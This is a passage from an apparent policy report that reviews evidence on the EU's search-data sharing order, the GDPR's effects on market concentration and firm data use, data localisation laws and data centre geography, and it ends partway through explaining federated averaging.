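The order is binding, and Google must start sharing data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Schwartz's *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (2026) reports that Google has challenged the order in the EU's General Court. Google says the order will expose people's private searches, and that its engineers identified several people in less than two hours when they tested an earlier version of the rules.

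The Commission replies that Google picked unusually easy cases and ignored the contracts and audits that will protect the data. Its own experts manually reviewed the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups of linked searches and found none that directly identified anyone. This is somewhat reassuring, but a test this small can't show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

The EU programme could provide evidence missing from the experiments. Cliqz lost its own data and gained none of Google's, and Allcott and colleagues only simulated what Bing would do with Google's records. From 2027, researchers may be able to see whether small search engines improve when they receive the leader's data, and whether anyone switches to them as a result.

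### From search engines to AI models

The results apply most directly to chatbots that search the web. To answer a question about yesterday's election, a chatbot needs to find the right pages, and records of what people clicked can help. The Commission says that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot have innovative language models but that Google's chatbots are better at finding web content because of Google's search data. None of the three experiments tested this claim, but judging by the Bing logs, Google's advantage over a large rival may be small.

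The experiments also predate much of the current technology. The Cliqz results are from 2020 and the Bing logs end in January 2023. A language model can now assess whether a page answers a question, even if nobody has clicked on that page. Search engines may therefore need fewer clicks than before, especially for rare queries. However, extra compute can't reveal which of two good pages people prefer.

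Search records would affect a developer's general lead much less. Knowing which page people choose when they search for "jaguar" doesn't teach a model to write software or prove theorems, and the EU rules also forbid using the data to train general-purpose models. The closest equivalent for an AI developer is its record of conversations with users, which the American and European remedies mostly don't cover. Those conversations contain much more than clicks do, including corrections, follow-up questions and whole documents, so the flat part of Bing's curve is weak evidence of how much they would help a rival.

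Allcott and colleagues' findings about habits may matter more for AI than their findings about data. If people never try an assistant other than the one that came with their phone, its developer can keep its lead even when rivals have equally good data. The Commission seems to share this concern. On the same day as the search decision, it ordered Google to let people activate rival assistants by voice on Android phones and use them to carry out tasks in other apps. Companies that buy AI models for their own software are less likely to stay with a default, because they can run several models on the same work and compare the results.

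Sharing the data also affects the power of governments. AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026) quotes Google's warning that the order would "endanger national security". Google also told the Commission that foreign governments, particularly the US, could seize shared data through their intelligence laws. That risk already exists to some extent, since Google is an American company and holds more detailed records than it has to share. But each new recipient gives hackers and governments another place to get the data. If the anonymisation works, a government that wants to know what one person searched for would learn little from the shared copies and would still have to go to Google.

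## Before-and-after studies: privacy law and market concentration

While the search experiments changed the data available to one company at a time, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) changed the rules for almost every company that serves Europeans. Legislators passed it in April 2016, and regulators began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. It makes collecting personal data and sharing it with other companies more expensive and legally riskier, though it doesn't order anyone to disperse data. Economists have therefore used it to study who gains when data becomes harder to pool.

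The GDPR covers any data that relates to an identifiable person, including the number in a cookie that lets a website recognise a browser. A company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, to use this data, and should collect no more than it needs. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

### How the comparison works

Most of these studies try to use difference-in-differences, which Johnson (2023) explains in *Economic research on privacy regulation*. Suppose European firms store 30 percent more data two years after the law takes effect, while similar American firms store 60 percent more. If the European firms would otherwise have kept pace with the American ones, the law left them with 19 percent less data (130 units instead of 160). Data from Europe alone would not reveal this reduction, because storage there still grew.

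The method assumes that Europe and the American comparison group would have followed similar trends without the law, and that the law did not affect the American group. Both assumptions are doubtful for the GDPR. It applies to foreign companies that serve people in the EU, and some companies extended its rules to all their customers because running two systems costs more. Any other shock to the European economy after May 2018 would also look like an effect of the law.

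### Fewer suppliers on each website

A web page usually loads material from many companies besides its owner, such as advertising exchanges, video hosts and services that count visitors. The visitor's browser contacts each of these suppliers and often sends something that identifies the visitor. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, used these contacts to observe data passing between companies. They took the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the US, Canada and the world, which came to about 27,000 distinct sites. They scanned these sites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that made them appear to be in France.

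They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each supplier's percentage market share and adds the squares. Ten equal suppliers give 1,000 and a monopoly gives 10,000.

| | Before the deadline | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per site, all types | 14.5 | −2.1 | +0.05 |
| Suppliers per site, advertising | 4.4 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
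| Concentration index, all types | 146 | +25 | +1 |
| Concentration index, advertising | 348 | +88 | +22 |
| Concentration index, visitor statistics | 4,116 | +239 | −6 |
| Concentration index, social media | 4,251 | +161 | −155 |

Within a week, sites had cut their suppliers by about 15 percent and concentration had risen by 17 percent. That rise was only 25 points on a scale of 10,000, but the index counts each of Google's services as a separate supplier. Together, those services went from 28.8 to 31.9 percent of all links between sites and suppliers. If the index counted them as one supplier, Google alone would contribute 829 points before the deadline and 1,018 after it, a rise of 189. American regulators used a threshold of 100 points when deciding which mergers to examine closely.

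Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a rival's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Without Google and Facebook, the index would have fallen slightly, from 46 to 43. Both companies lost reach, with Facebook falling from 49.8 to 45.0 percent of the sites, but their share of the data grew because the total flow shrank by more.

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 sites from May 2017 to November 2018, so they could account for the trend before the law. They found the same pattern but a much smaller shift. Google's market share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7 percent, and their index, which treats each company as a single supplier, rose by 16 points from 951. Google's share rose by 1.4 percentage points in visitor statistics and 0.4 in advertising, but fell by 1.1 in video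 and audio players.

Part of the gap probably comes from where the two teams collected their data. The crawler behind the main data of Peukert and colleagues was in California, so it received the pages that sites show to Americans, and 62 percent of the sites had neither an EU owner nor an EU audience. Even those sites contacted 2 percent fewer outside addresses, compared with 8 percent fewer for European sites with European audiences. Sites outside the law's scope were therefore not a clean comparison group, and neither team found a better one. Both teams rely mainly on timing to connect the changes to the law. In the French scans, three quarters of the drop came within a few days of the deadline, and it is hard to think of another reason for thousands of sites to drop suppliers that week.

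### Why a limit on data can favour large firms

The speed of the drop also helps identify its cause. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's theory, losing data hurts small firms most because their products get worse faster. But no advertising company's product could have got much worse over a long weekend, and website owners were instead choosing suppliers with legal risk in mind.

Under the GDPR, a website can share liability for what its suppliers do with visitors' data. Peukert and colleagues argue that websites unable to assess this risk will use fewer suppliers and prefer large ones, which have more resources for legal challenges. A company that moves data between its own services can also control the risk itself, whereas sending data to another company requires disclosure and can make both companies liable. Google runs advertising, visitor statistics and video services, so it can do internally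 what smaller suppliers could do only by exchanging data with each other.

The law therefore reduced the number of companies receiving the same data, which isn't the same as dispersing it. Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose by 19 percent among suppliers likely to use personal data and by 6 percent among other suppliers. The law's effect resembles that of the ban on data sales in Jones and Tonetti's model, which also protected incumbents.

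Economists had also expected consent to help familiar brands. People may agree to share data with Google more readily than with a company they have never heard of, and a single consent can cover many Google products. But in 2018, concentration rose by 25 points both on sites that used a consent tool and on sites that didn't. This is weak evidence against the theory, because sites rarely gave visitors a real choice. A survey of 1,000 popular European sites, which Johnson and colleagues cite, found none that named its suppliers on the first consent screen, and a supplier's reputation can't influence visitors who never see its name.

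The simplest way privacy law can favour large firms is through fixed costs. If a data protection officer costs €100,000 a year, a firm with €1 million in sales spends 10 percent of its revenue on one, while a firm with €10 billion spends 0.001 percent. Other costs, including security, customers' requests to see or delete their records, and liability for leaks, grow with the amount of data. Records of what firms stored and computed give some idea of how much these costs burdened firms of different sizes.

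### Less data and less computing

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) has the best comparison group of any of these studies. It uses a large cloud provider's monthly records from 2015 to 2021, covering about 37,000 firms. It compares firms that used only European data centres with firms in the same industry that had similar earlier usage but used only American data centres. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law. The main analysis stops in March 2020 to avoid the pandemic.

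In the first year under the GDPR, the European firms stored 13 percent less data than the comparison implied and did 8 percent less computing. In the second year, the gaps were 26 and 15 percent. These figures are differences in logarithms, and as ordinary percentages the second-year gaps are about 23 and 14. The firms may have added data more slowly rather than deleted any. They could also have moved data to another provider or to their own machines, but the results were similar for firms that used only this provider and for start-ups, which seldom own servers.

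The drop in computing suggests that compute can't easily replace data, since firms would otherwise have bought more computing when data became more expensive. Demirer and colleagues use firms' responses to cloud prices to estimate an elasticity of substitution between data and compute of 0.32 in manufacturing, 0.41 in services and 0.44 in software, which makes the two strong complements.

If data and compute are complements, taking the same share of data from everyone should hurt the firms with the most compute. But the GDPR instead raised the price of data, by an estimated 29 percent for the smallest fifth of firms and 14 percent for the largest fifth. Firms that relied more on computing also faced smaller increases. The unequal cost of compliance therefore worked against any levelling effect the loss of data might have had.

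The burden was still small. Data accounts for less than a quarter of these firms' combined spending on data and computing, and both are a small part of their total costs. The average 22 percent increase in the cost of data therefore raised production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, depending on the industry. Small firms paid more, but few would have closed because of an increase that size. However, the estimate leaves out fixed costs and lost innovation, either of which could matter more to a small company.

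The elasticities don't apply directly to AI training. These firms use the cloud for things like websites, logistics and accounting, and a firm with fewer customer records has less to process. An AI developer can more easily replace missing text with compute, as the scaling law's elasticity of about 0.75 suggests.

### Profits and new products

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) covers more than 276,000 patent-holding firms outside the EU between 2011 and 2020. It compares industries that sell a large share of their output to EU consumers with industries that sell less. Technology firms' profits fell by 2.1 percent while their sales didn't change, which suggests that profits fell because of compliance costs rather than lost customers. The losses fell mostly on smaller companies and tapered off after a year.

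An earlier draft, *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), put the fall in profits at 8 percent across all the firms it covered, with large technology companies almost unaffected. Such a large change in the estimate is a reason to treat both versions with caution, and Frey and Presidente don't insist that the law caused the fall. But Koski and Valmari, in *Short-term Impacts of the GDPR on Firm Performance*, found a similar divide by size inside the EU. Profit margins at data-intensive European firms grew by 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points less than at their American counterparts, and small and medium-sized firms did worst.

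The most dramatic figures come from mobile apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the loss of about a third of the available apps to the GDPR, and report that the rate of new apps fell by half. Such a fall would protect incumbents for years, because some of the missing apps might have become serious rivals. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study has no control condition, probably overestimates the exits, and may have blamed the GDPR for changes in the Play Store that had other causes.

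By contrast, *Data Privacy, Scaling, and Firm Scope* (2024) links stronger privacy protection to large decreases in how much firms scale up and in the range of businesses they enter. If this also holds for the biggest companies, privacy law may limit their power by making it harder to use data from one business to expand into another.

### Fading effects and weak enforcement

By December 2018, the average site had as many suppliers as before the GDPR deadline, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. The harm to competition could reasonably be seen as temporary, but advertising, which regulators had criticised most, was still 6 percent more concentrated than before. The number of suppliers per site had also been growing by about 6 percent a year, so without the law it would probably have reached 15, and the actual number was about 3 percent below that.

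The recovery may also mean that website owners stopped worrying about enforcement. Regulators issued no fines over websites' use of these suppliers until December 2020, and 21 of 30 national authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed. Many sites kept contacting suppliers before visitors consented. If owners did stop worrying, the studies measured the effect of a law that companies feared for a few months, and strict enforcement could have had a larger effect on both data use and concentration.

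Data use didn't recover in the same way. Peukert and colleagues found that sites covered by the law continued to use fewer suppliers that set cookies, even as their other outside connections recovered. In the cloud records, the gap in data use between European and American firms widened for two years and then began to level off. So the law seems to have reduced data use for longer than it increased concentration, although neither website study continued past 2018.

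Large fines went mainly to large companies. Johnson counts 1,279 published fines by September 2022. Most were for €10,000 or less, but the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. In May 2023 Meta was fined a further €1.2 billion for processing Europeans' data in the US. Such fines could offset some of the advantage that large companies get from cheaper compliance, but most of the data in these studies predates them.

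### Privacy law and AI developers

The studies also end before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and they measure website suppliers, cloud use, profits and apps, not a frontier AI developer's lead over its rivals. Demirer and colleagues exclude multinational firms, which rules out the companies that train the most capable models. The closest evidence on AI is a 2020 study by Bessen and colleagues, cited by Peukert and colleagues, in which AI start-ups diverted some of their limited resources to dealing with the GDPR.

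The cloud records suggest that the GDPR left European firms with less data than American ones. The cost to the firms was small, and ordinary business records may contribute little to frontier AI, so this puts Europe at most at a modest disadvantage to the United States. The GDPR's rules on sending data abroad may also affect where companies build data centres. The law applies to public bodies too, but these studies cover only companies, so they provide no evidence on whether it limits a government's power over its own population.

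How far these mechanisms apply to AI developers probably depends on the type of data. Privacy law has little to do with mathematics problems or most computer code. Web text contains a lot of personal data, but leading developers and newcomers both collect it from people they have no direct relationship with, so the leaders' main advantage is that they can better afford lawyers and fines. Conversations with chatbots are more like the advertising case. A developer with hundreds of millions of users can ask them for permission directly and keep the records inside the company. A newcomer would have to get such records from someone else, the kind of transfer the GDPR makes risky.

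## Cross-country studies: localisation laws and who runs the infrastructure

The GDPR also restricts sending personal data out of the EU, and most countries now have some law of this kind. Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, cite a count of 172 countries and autonomous regions by 2024. Governments often hope that these laws will bring data and the machines that process it into the country, and make it less dependent on foreign technology companies. Researchers can count data centres more easily than they can find out who controls the machines inside.

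### From free flow to permission for every transfer

In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a scale that ranks these laws by what a company must do before sending personal data abroad.

| Level | What the company must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because no law covers private companies' transfers | United States, Afghanistan |
| 1 | Nothing beforehand, but it is liable for misuse abroad | Canada, India |
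| 2 | Judge for itself whether the recipient protects data well enough, or rely on consent or a contract | Australia, South Africa |
| 3 | Send data only to countries that a public authority has approved, or rely on consent or approved contract terms | Japan, Nigeria |
| 4 | The same as level 3, and stay responsible for how the recipient handles the data | EU, United Kingdom |
| 5 | Get a regulator's permission for each transfer, except to approved countries | Russia, Saudi Arabia |
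| 6 | Get permission for every transfer, and often store the data at home as well | China, Egypt |

The scale ranks only general privacy laws, so it misses rules aimed at particular industries or rival countries. India is at level 1, but *Cloud Strategy & Data Localization* (Akkaya and Ülgen, 2026) reports that its central bank requires companies to store payment data only in India. The United States is at level 0, but since 2025 it has restricted deals that could give "countries of concern" access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk.

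Data localisation laws only partly overlap with this scale. The OECD and World Trade Organization's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) reports that 14 percent of localisation measures directly target personal data. Most apply to finance, telecommunications, cloud computing or the public sector, and they vary a lot in strictness. Swedish companies must keep their accounting records in Sweden for seven years, but they can send copies anywhere. Australia requires electronic health records to stay in the country, but lets patients and registered healthcare providers open them from abroad. China requires operators of critical infrastructure to store "important data" in the country and get official approval before sending it abroad.

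Only a law like China's keeps data away from a foreign developer. Sweden's law gives the authorities access to a copy of the data without reducing anyone else's access.

### Counting data centres

Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested whether stricter transfer restrictions lead companies to open more data centres at home. Their study covered 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. By the end of that period, 71 of them had adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's (level 4 or above). For each of the 71, they compared the change in openings after the new law with the change in countries that had not yet reached level 4.

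They used an AI model, Claude Sonnet, to read the laws and place them on the scale. A human reviewer agreed with its placement of all 20 laws in a random sample. But when they reworded the instructions, the two most different versions produced different results in 14 percent of cases on whether a law reached level 4.

| Countries | Openings per year before the law | Extra openings per year after it | 95% margin of error |
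|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 | +0.7 | −1.2 to +2.6 |
| Close to final consumers | 4.0 | +1.3 | +0.02 to +2.6 |
| Far from final consumers | 2.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 to +0.6 |
| Larger economies | 4.8 | +1.0 | −0.1 to +2.2 |
| Smaller economies | 0.04 | 0.0 | −0.1 to +0.1 |

An economy is close to final consumers if few stages of production separate its industries from the people who buy the finished product. Retailing, for example, is closer than mining. Kässi and Lehdonvirta assume that industries near the consumer handle more personal data, so transfer restrictions affect them most. Openings rose by a third in countries close to consumers, but the researchers found no measurable response in countries far from consumers or in smaller economies.

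A government that tightens its privacy law may also be subsidising data centres or improving the power grid, which could produce the same pattern. Kässi and Lehdonvirta therefore repeated the analysis for cryptocurrency mining sites, which also benefit from cheap power and friendly planning rules but process no personal data. The number of mining sites didn't change in response to the laws, which makes a general building boom a less likely explanation. Data centre openings in neighbouring countries didn't fall, so the new ones probably weren't diverted from there. The comparison with neighbours can't show whether the new data centres replaced capacity further away, such as in the United States.

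The one-third figure is still fragile. Countries opened no data centres in 68 percent of the country-years studied, while one country opened 189 in a single year, so a few extreme values can obscure the rest. Kässi and Lehdonvirta also tested six subgroups, which raises the odds that one of them shows an effect by chance. When they corrected for this, the result for consumer-facing economies was no longer statistically significant, but it became highly significant once they also capped the extreme values.

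They also measured electrical capacity, but the result looks too large. In consumer-facing economies, new capacity rose by 79 megawatts a year from an earlier average of 17, more than a fourfold increase. The number of sites rose by only a third, so the new sites would have to be enormous to explain this. The capacity database records each site's latest size, not its size at opening, so later expansions probably account for some of the difference.

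### Why large markets get the buildings

Kässi and Lehdonvirta explain the uneven response with a simple model. Companies can compute at home or rent computing abroad, where it is cheaper. The law forces them to do at least a share s of it at home, which raises the average price to

p = p_R + s(p_L − p_R)

where p_R is the price of remote computing and p_L the price of local computing. As the average price rises, companies compute less in total, but they do more of it at home. Domestic computing grows only if the second effect outweighs the first.

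Suppose remote computing costs 1 per unit, and a new law raises the share of computing that must be done domestically from 20 to 50 percent. Suppose also that total computing is inversely proportional to the square of the average price, as it is under one version of the model. If domestic computing costs 1.2 per unit, the average price rises from 1.04 to 1.10. Total computing falls by 11 percent, but domestic computing more than doubles. If domestic computing costs 5, perhaps because electricity is scarce, the average price rises from 1.8 to 3. Total computing falls by 64 percent, and even domestic computing falls by 10 percent.

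These invented numbers show how the same law can attract data centres to one country and only raise costs in another. They also show how the GDPR could have reduced computing by European firms, as Demirer and colleagues found, while more data centres opened in Europe. Kässi and Lehdonvirta found a stronger response in countries that generate more electricity, as the model predicts, but these countries also tend to have larger economies.

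Transfer restrictions may narrow some gaps in power between states and widen others. They may help a large economy catch up with the United States in the number of data centres on its soil. But small and poorly connected countries pay the compliance costs and gain few or no data centres, so they may fall further behind the large economies.

### Who opens the new sites

Kässi and Lehdonvirta can't tell whether local companies or foreign ones such as Amazon opened the new data centres in response to the laws. Their data comes largely from company filings, so it covers listed firms and large operators better than small local companies or government facilities. They acknowledge that the laws could entrench hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large cloud data centres worldwide, if those companies own most of the new sites.

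*Regulating the cloud*, a master's thesis that Lehdonvirta supervised at Aalto University, looks only at hyperscalers. It compares their announcements of new availability zones (groups of data centres that a cloud company runs as a unit) before and after countries tightened their rules. It finds no evidence that announcements increased after the rules tightened, even in richer countries or the largest economies. The thesis suggests that hyperscalers choose sites for their energy supply, economies of scale and network connections, and meet transfer rules by changing their contracts and internal organisation instead of moving machines.

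Together, the two studies suggest that operators other than hyperscalers opened the extra sites. But hyperscalers also rent space in other companies' buildings, so they could still be the main tenants. Localisation laws may also have an effect on hyperscalers that is too small for the thesis to detect.

Recent cloud expansion has no obvious relationship to how strict a country's localisation law is. According to S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026), Mexico and Indonesia each gained two cloud regions in 2025. Mexico is at level 2 of the scale, while the OECD and WTO use Indonesia as an example of the strictest type of localisation. Türkiye relaxed its transfer rules in 2024, and in late 2025 Google and the phone company Turkcell announced plans for a cloud region there.

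### The pull towards Europe

In *Regulatory Power Beyond the Brussels Effect*, Meyer (2026) argues that EU rules draw hyperscalers to Europe. Earlier scholars, following Anu Bradford, emphasised the "Brussels effect", in which companies adopt EU standards worldwide because following one set of rules is cheaper than following several. Meyer points out that companies can use one standard worldwide only if other governments' rules are compatible with the EU's. When the rules conflict, it is hard to send European data abroad legally, so cloud customers want to keep it in the EU, and cloud companies build capacity there to keep those customers. Meyer calls this the "pull-in effect" and argues that it makes Europe less vulnerable to foreign pressure.

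Data transfers to the United States show how such a conflict arises. The EU's top court struck down one legal arrangement for them in 2015 and its replacement in 2020, the second time because American law didn't protect Europeans' data well enough. A third arrangement has been in place since 2023, but lawyers still advise companies to prepare for the court to strike it down too, according to Orrick's *Data Localization and the Sovereign Cloud* (2026). The EU has no general law requiring companies to keep data in Europe, but doing so avoids that risk.

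Meyer's exploratory case study explains why a cloud company might build in Europe but doesn't estimate how much the company would have built without privacy laws. Even without those laws, European customers would want nearby servers because they respond faster.

The pull-in effect has also not stopped American companies from taking most of the European market. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers' Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) gives these companies' share of cloud revenue in Europe:

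| | Share of the European cloud market |
|---|---|
| European companies, 2017 | 29% |
| European companies, 2022 | 15% |
| European companies, 2025 | About 15% |
| Amazon, Microsoft and Google together, 2025 | 70% |

European companies more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. The two largest, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, each had 2 percent of the market. The three American companies hold a similar position in Europe to the one they hold elsewhere. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) puts their share of worldwide spending at 67 percent.

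The European companies lost most of this market share while the GDPR was coming into force. The law may not have caused the loss, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google could spend far more on new services. But customers can evidently keep data in Europe without keeping it with a European company. AI developers are also becoming infrastructure companies. Anthropic and SpaceX were among the world's ten largest cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

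### Whose orders the cloud company follows

Storing data locally doesn't stop a cloud company's home country from demanding it. The US CLOUD Act, for example, lets US authorities demand data that US cloud companies hold anywhere in the world, although the companies can challenge these demands in court, as CEPA's *Unlock Data Flows Within Europe* notes.

The EU's Data Act, by contrast, requires cloud companies to protect non-personal data in the EU against foreign government access that would break European law. A company that receives an American order for such data might therefore have to disobey one government or the other. Local storage gives European courts more leverage in that dispute but doesn't guarantee that they prevail.

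Data can also be open to foreign access when the provider isn't American-owned. Orrick describes a case in which an Ontario court ordered OVHcloud to give Canadian police data, even though the company is French and the data was stored on European servers.

Customers can protect stored data by encrypting it and holding the keys themselves, so that the cloud company has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for backups but helps less with AI, because a server normally has to decrypt records before it can train a model on them.

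A foreign government may also want to cut off a service rather than read the data. IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, quotes an executive at Deutsche Telekom's IT arm who says European customers increasingly worry about this. She points to the International Criminal Court, which temporarily lost access to Microsoft services, and to export limits on some AI models. Keeping a server inside the country gives little protection if its software stops working when a foreign company withdraws support.

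### Rules about ownership

Because of these problems, some governments have added rules about who runs the cloud service. France has one of the strictest sets, a certificate called SecNumCloud that applies to public-sector use. To get it, a provider must

- be immune to data requests from governments outside the EU;
- store and process customers' data in the EU;
- administer and supervise the service from the EU;
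- have its registered office, central administration and main place of business in the EU.

Only the second of these is a rule about where data is kept. Amazon could meet it by building another data centre near Paris, but it couldn't meet the fourth without setting up a different kind of company.

American companies have entered the market through joint ventures. S3NS, a venture between Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales, has the SecNumCloud certificate. It also takes part in a contract worth up to €180 million over six years, which the European Commission awarded in April 2026 to four groups led by European companies. This arrangement may well block American legal demands, since the company that holds the data is French. But the service relies on Google's technology, so Google still earns money from it, and France would struggle to run it for long if Google stopped supplying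 updates.

In June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would extend ownership rules to public bodies across the EU. It did so partly because European providers were losing market share, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes four levels of assurance that public buyers could require. The first requires infrastructure in the EU, and the second requires demonstrated independence from non-EU countries. The third adds requirements for European ownership, control and staff. The fourth requires control of the whole supply chain, without foreign interference.

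The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations back the proposed act, while its critics, most of them from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Some Europeans think it is too weak. Warso and Irion argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that it treats dependence on foreign companies as an information security risk and will probably preserve the status quo.

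Strict ownership rules are also hard to apply widely because European suppliers are still much smaller than American ones. Germany's cybersecurity agency says relying only on local cloud services is often impossible. A government could instead limit the hyperscalers' market power. Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026) reports that the Commission has decided Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses should face strict competition rules.

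### What separation costs

The OECD and WTO have simulated how different data rules would affect the world economy. Each row of the table shows the change in world output if every country adopted the policy.

| Policy | Change in world output |
|---|---|
| Allow transfers abroad only case by case ("full fragmentation") | −4.5% |
| Allow transfers to rival geopolitical blocs only case by case | More than −1% |
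| Require local storage and ban transfers in finance, telecommunications and IT services | −0.5% |
| Require a local copy but allow transfers | Less than −0.1% |
| Abolish localisation laws | +0.18% |
| Abolish all transfer restrictions | Nearly −1% |
| Adopt open rules with safeguards | +1.77% |

The often-quoted 4.5 percent figure therefore applies to a world where every country has rules roughly like China's. In the same model, existing localisation laws reduce world output by about 0.2 percent, although poor countries would gain more than 1 percent if every country abolished them.

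These are simulations, and some of the inputs are weak. The OECD and WTO used a model of world trade fitted to 2017 data. They estimated the cost of transfer restrictions from trade statistics, but took the cost of local storage from an online questionnaire that 85 businesses completed. About 30 percent of respondents said they didn't know what local storage would cost them.

The estimate of how much customers' trust is worth also drew on this questionnaire. Without the benefit from trust, abolishing all transfer restrictions would raise output instead of lowering it, because companies would save on compliance and lose nothing. The OECD and WTO describe the scenarios as hypothetical and say they didn't set out to measure the cost of current laws precisely.

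Localisation also requires expensive duplicate data centres. Akkaya and Ülgen cite an average construction cost of $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, so a 100-megawatt data centre costs about $1 billion. A company that could have served several countries from one site has to pay part of that cost again in each country. Large companies can afford this more easily, just as they can more easily afford GDPR compliance.

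Separation may also slow innovation. Kässi and Lehdonvirta cite Zheng and Wang (2020), who studied innovation in China after the government blocked Google, as evidence that losing access to foreign knowledge causes measurable losses. But localisation keeps domestic data in the country without blocking foreign information, so on its own it may do much less harm. A country can require its hospitals to store records at home and still let its engineers read everything published abroad.

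### The case for localisation

One argument for localisation is that when a bank keeps its records at home, the financial regulator can inspect them without asking a foreign court for help. Less restrictive rules can sometimes achieve this too. New Zealand lets companies store business records abroad if they meet conditions on access and data integrity. The EU forbids member states from requiring companies to store non-personal data locally rather than elsewhere in the EU, but obliges companies to make the data available to national authorities.

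Localisation might also help domestic industry. Kässi and Lehdonvirta cite a 2024 paper by Zhou for the idea that local data gives domestic firms a stronger incentive to innovate. However, a local server doesn't give local firms access to the data on it. If an American platform stores its Indian users' records in Mumbai, Indian start-ups still can't train on them unless another law makes the platform share them. Domestic companies gain more directly if the rules push customers towards them, but Europe's market shares suggest that location rules don't reliably do that.

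Protection from coercion is probably the best argument for localisation laws. A country whose tax system or hospitals depend on a foreign cloud company could have those services shut down in a political dispute. Kässi and Lehdonvirta think this can justify strict transfer rules as a kind of insurance, at least in countries with a large enough market to attract the data centres. The rules protect a country much more if a domestic company can keep the service running on its own, which requires ownership rules and local expertise. Akkaya and Ülgen recommend strict localisation only for a limited set of critical data and systems, and would let most other data cross borders under safeguards.

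Localisation also gives the government easier access to its own citizens' data. The OECD and WTO note that some localisation laws are meant to let national security services read the data. Akkaya and Ülgen write that in Russia, localisation deepened surveillance and added to the pressure on companies to leave.

### Has localisation narrowed a frontier developer's lead?

No study in this section finds that data localisation has limited the concentration of power through AI. Such an effect would be hard to detect by comparing countries, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China, and most of the 158 countries had none before or after any localisation law. The United States and China both lead in AI but are at opposite ends of the OECD scale of data transfer rules, which suggests that these rules don't decide who leads.

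China is the best candidate for a case where localisation has succeeded. It has had strict localisation rules since its 2017 Cybersecurity Law, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 nearly matches Google's Gemma 4 on the MMLU test. But the government also blocked foreign competitors, and Chinese developers serve a huge domestic market. They may also have learned from American models through distillation. Nobody has separated the effect of localisation from these other factors. To reduce the burden on business, the government eased some of its rules on sending data abroad in 2024.

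India is a weaker test. Its best-known localisation rule covers payment records, which can help detect fraud but are of little use for training a general-purpose model. India's general privacy law allows other personal data to leave the country unless the government blocks a particular destination.

The EU has remained dependent on American cloud companies while restricting data transfers abroad. Kässi and Lehdonvirta warn that a country may build domestic data centres to handle the data its law covers and still rely on foreign computing for frontier AI. A data centre that stores customer records may have few or none of the chips needed to train a leading model.

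The closest thing to direct evidence concerns sales. According to the OECD and WTO, Sun and Trefler (2023) found that adopting AI multiplied a digital service's foreign users by ten, but that the effect was half as large in countries with strong data restrictions. If this applies to frontier developers, localisation could reduce their foreign revenue and the usage data that comes with it, but it wouldn't remove anything from the models they have already trained.

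Localisation could matter more for rare data. An EU law on health data lets member states require that health records stay in the EU, unless the Commission has approved the destination country's protections. It also makes foreign access conditional on Europeans getting equivalent access in return. That gives European governments something to bargain with, since an American developer can't easily find substitutes for the records of millions of European patients.

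But such a rule controls where the records are, and a developer may not need to move them. It could rent servers in Europe, train a medical model there with the hospitals' permission, and take the finished model home. To prevent this, the law would also have to restrict the training or export of the model.

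## Deployed systems: training on data that stays with its holders

A developer that can't move health records out of Europe can use federated learning instead of renting servers there. With this method, the hospitals train the model on their own machines. The US government has already used it on data from three nuclear weapons laboratories.

### How federated averaging works

Sherpa.ai (2026), in *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data*, describes the standard method, federated averaging. With three hospitals, each round has four steps:

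1. The aggregator sends every hospital the current model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records, which changes the model's parameters.
3. Each hospital sends its new parameters to the aggregator.
4. The aggregator averages them and sends the result back for the next round.

Hospitals with more records count for more in the average:

w = (n1 × w1 + n2 × w2 + n3 × w3) / (n1 + n2 + n3)

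Here w1, w2 and w3 are the three hospitals' values for one parameter after local training, and n1, n2 and n3 are the numbers of records they hold. Suppose the parameter starts the round at 0.40.

| Hospital | Records | Weight in the average | Value after local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 0.90 |
| B | 3,000 | 30% | 0.60 |
| C | 6,000 | 60% | 0.50 |

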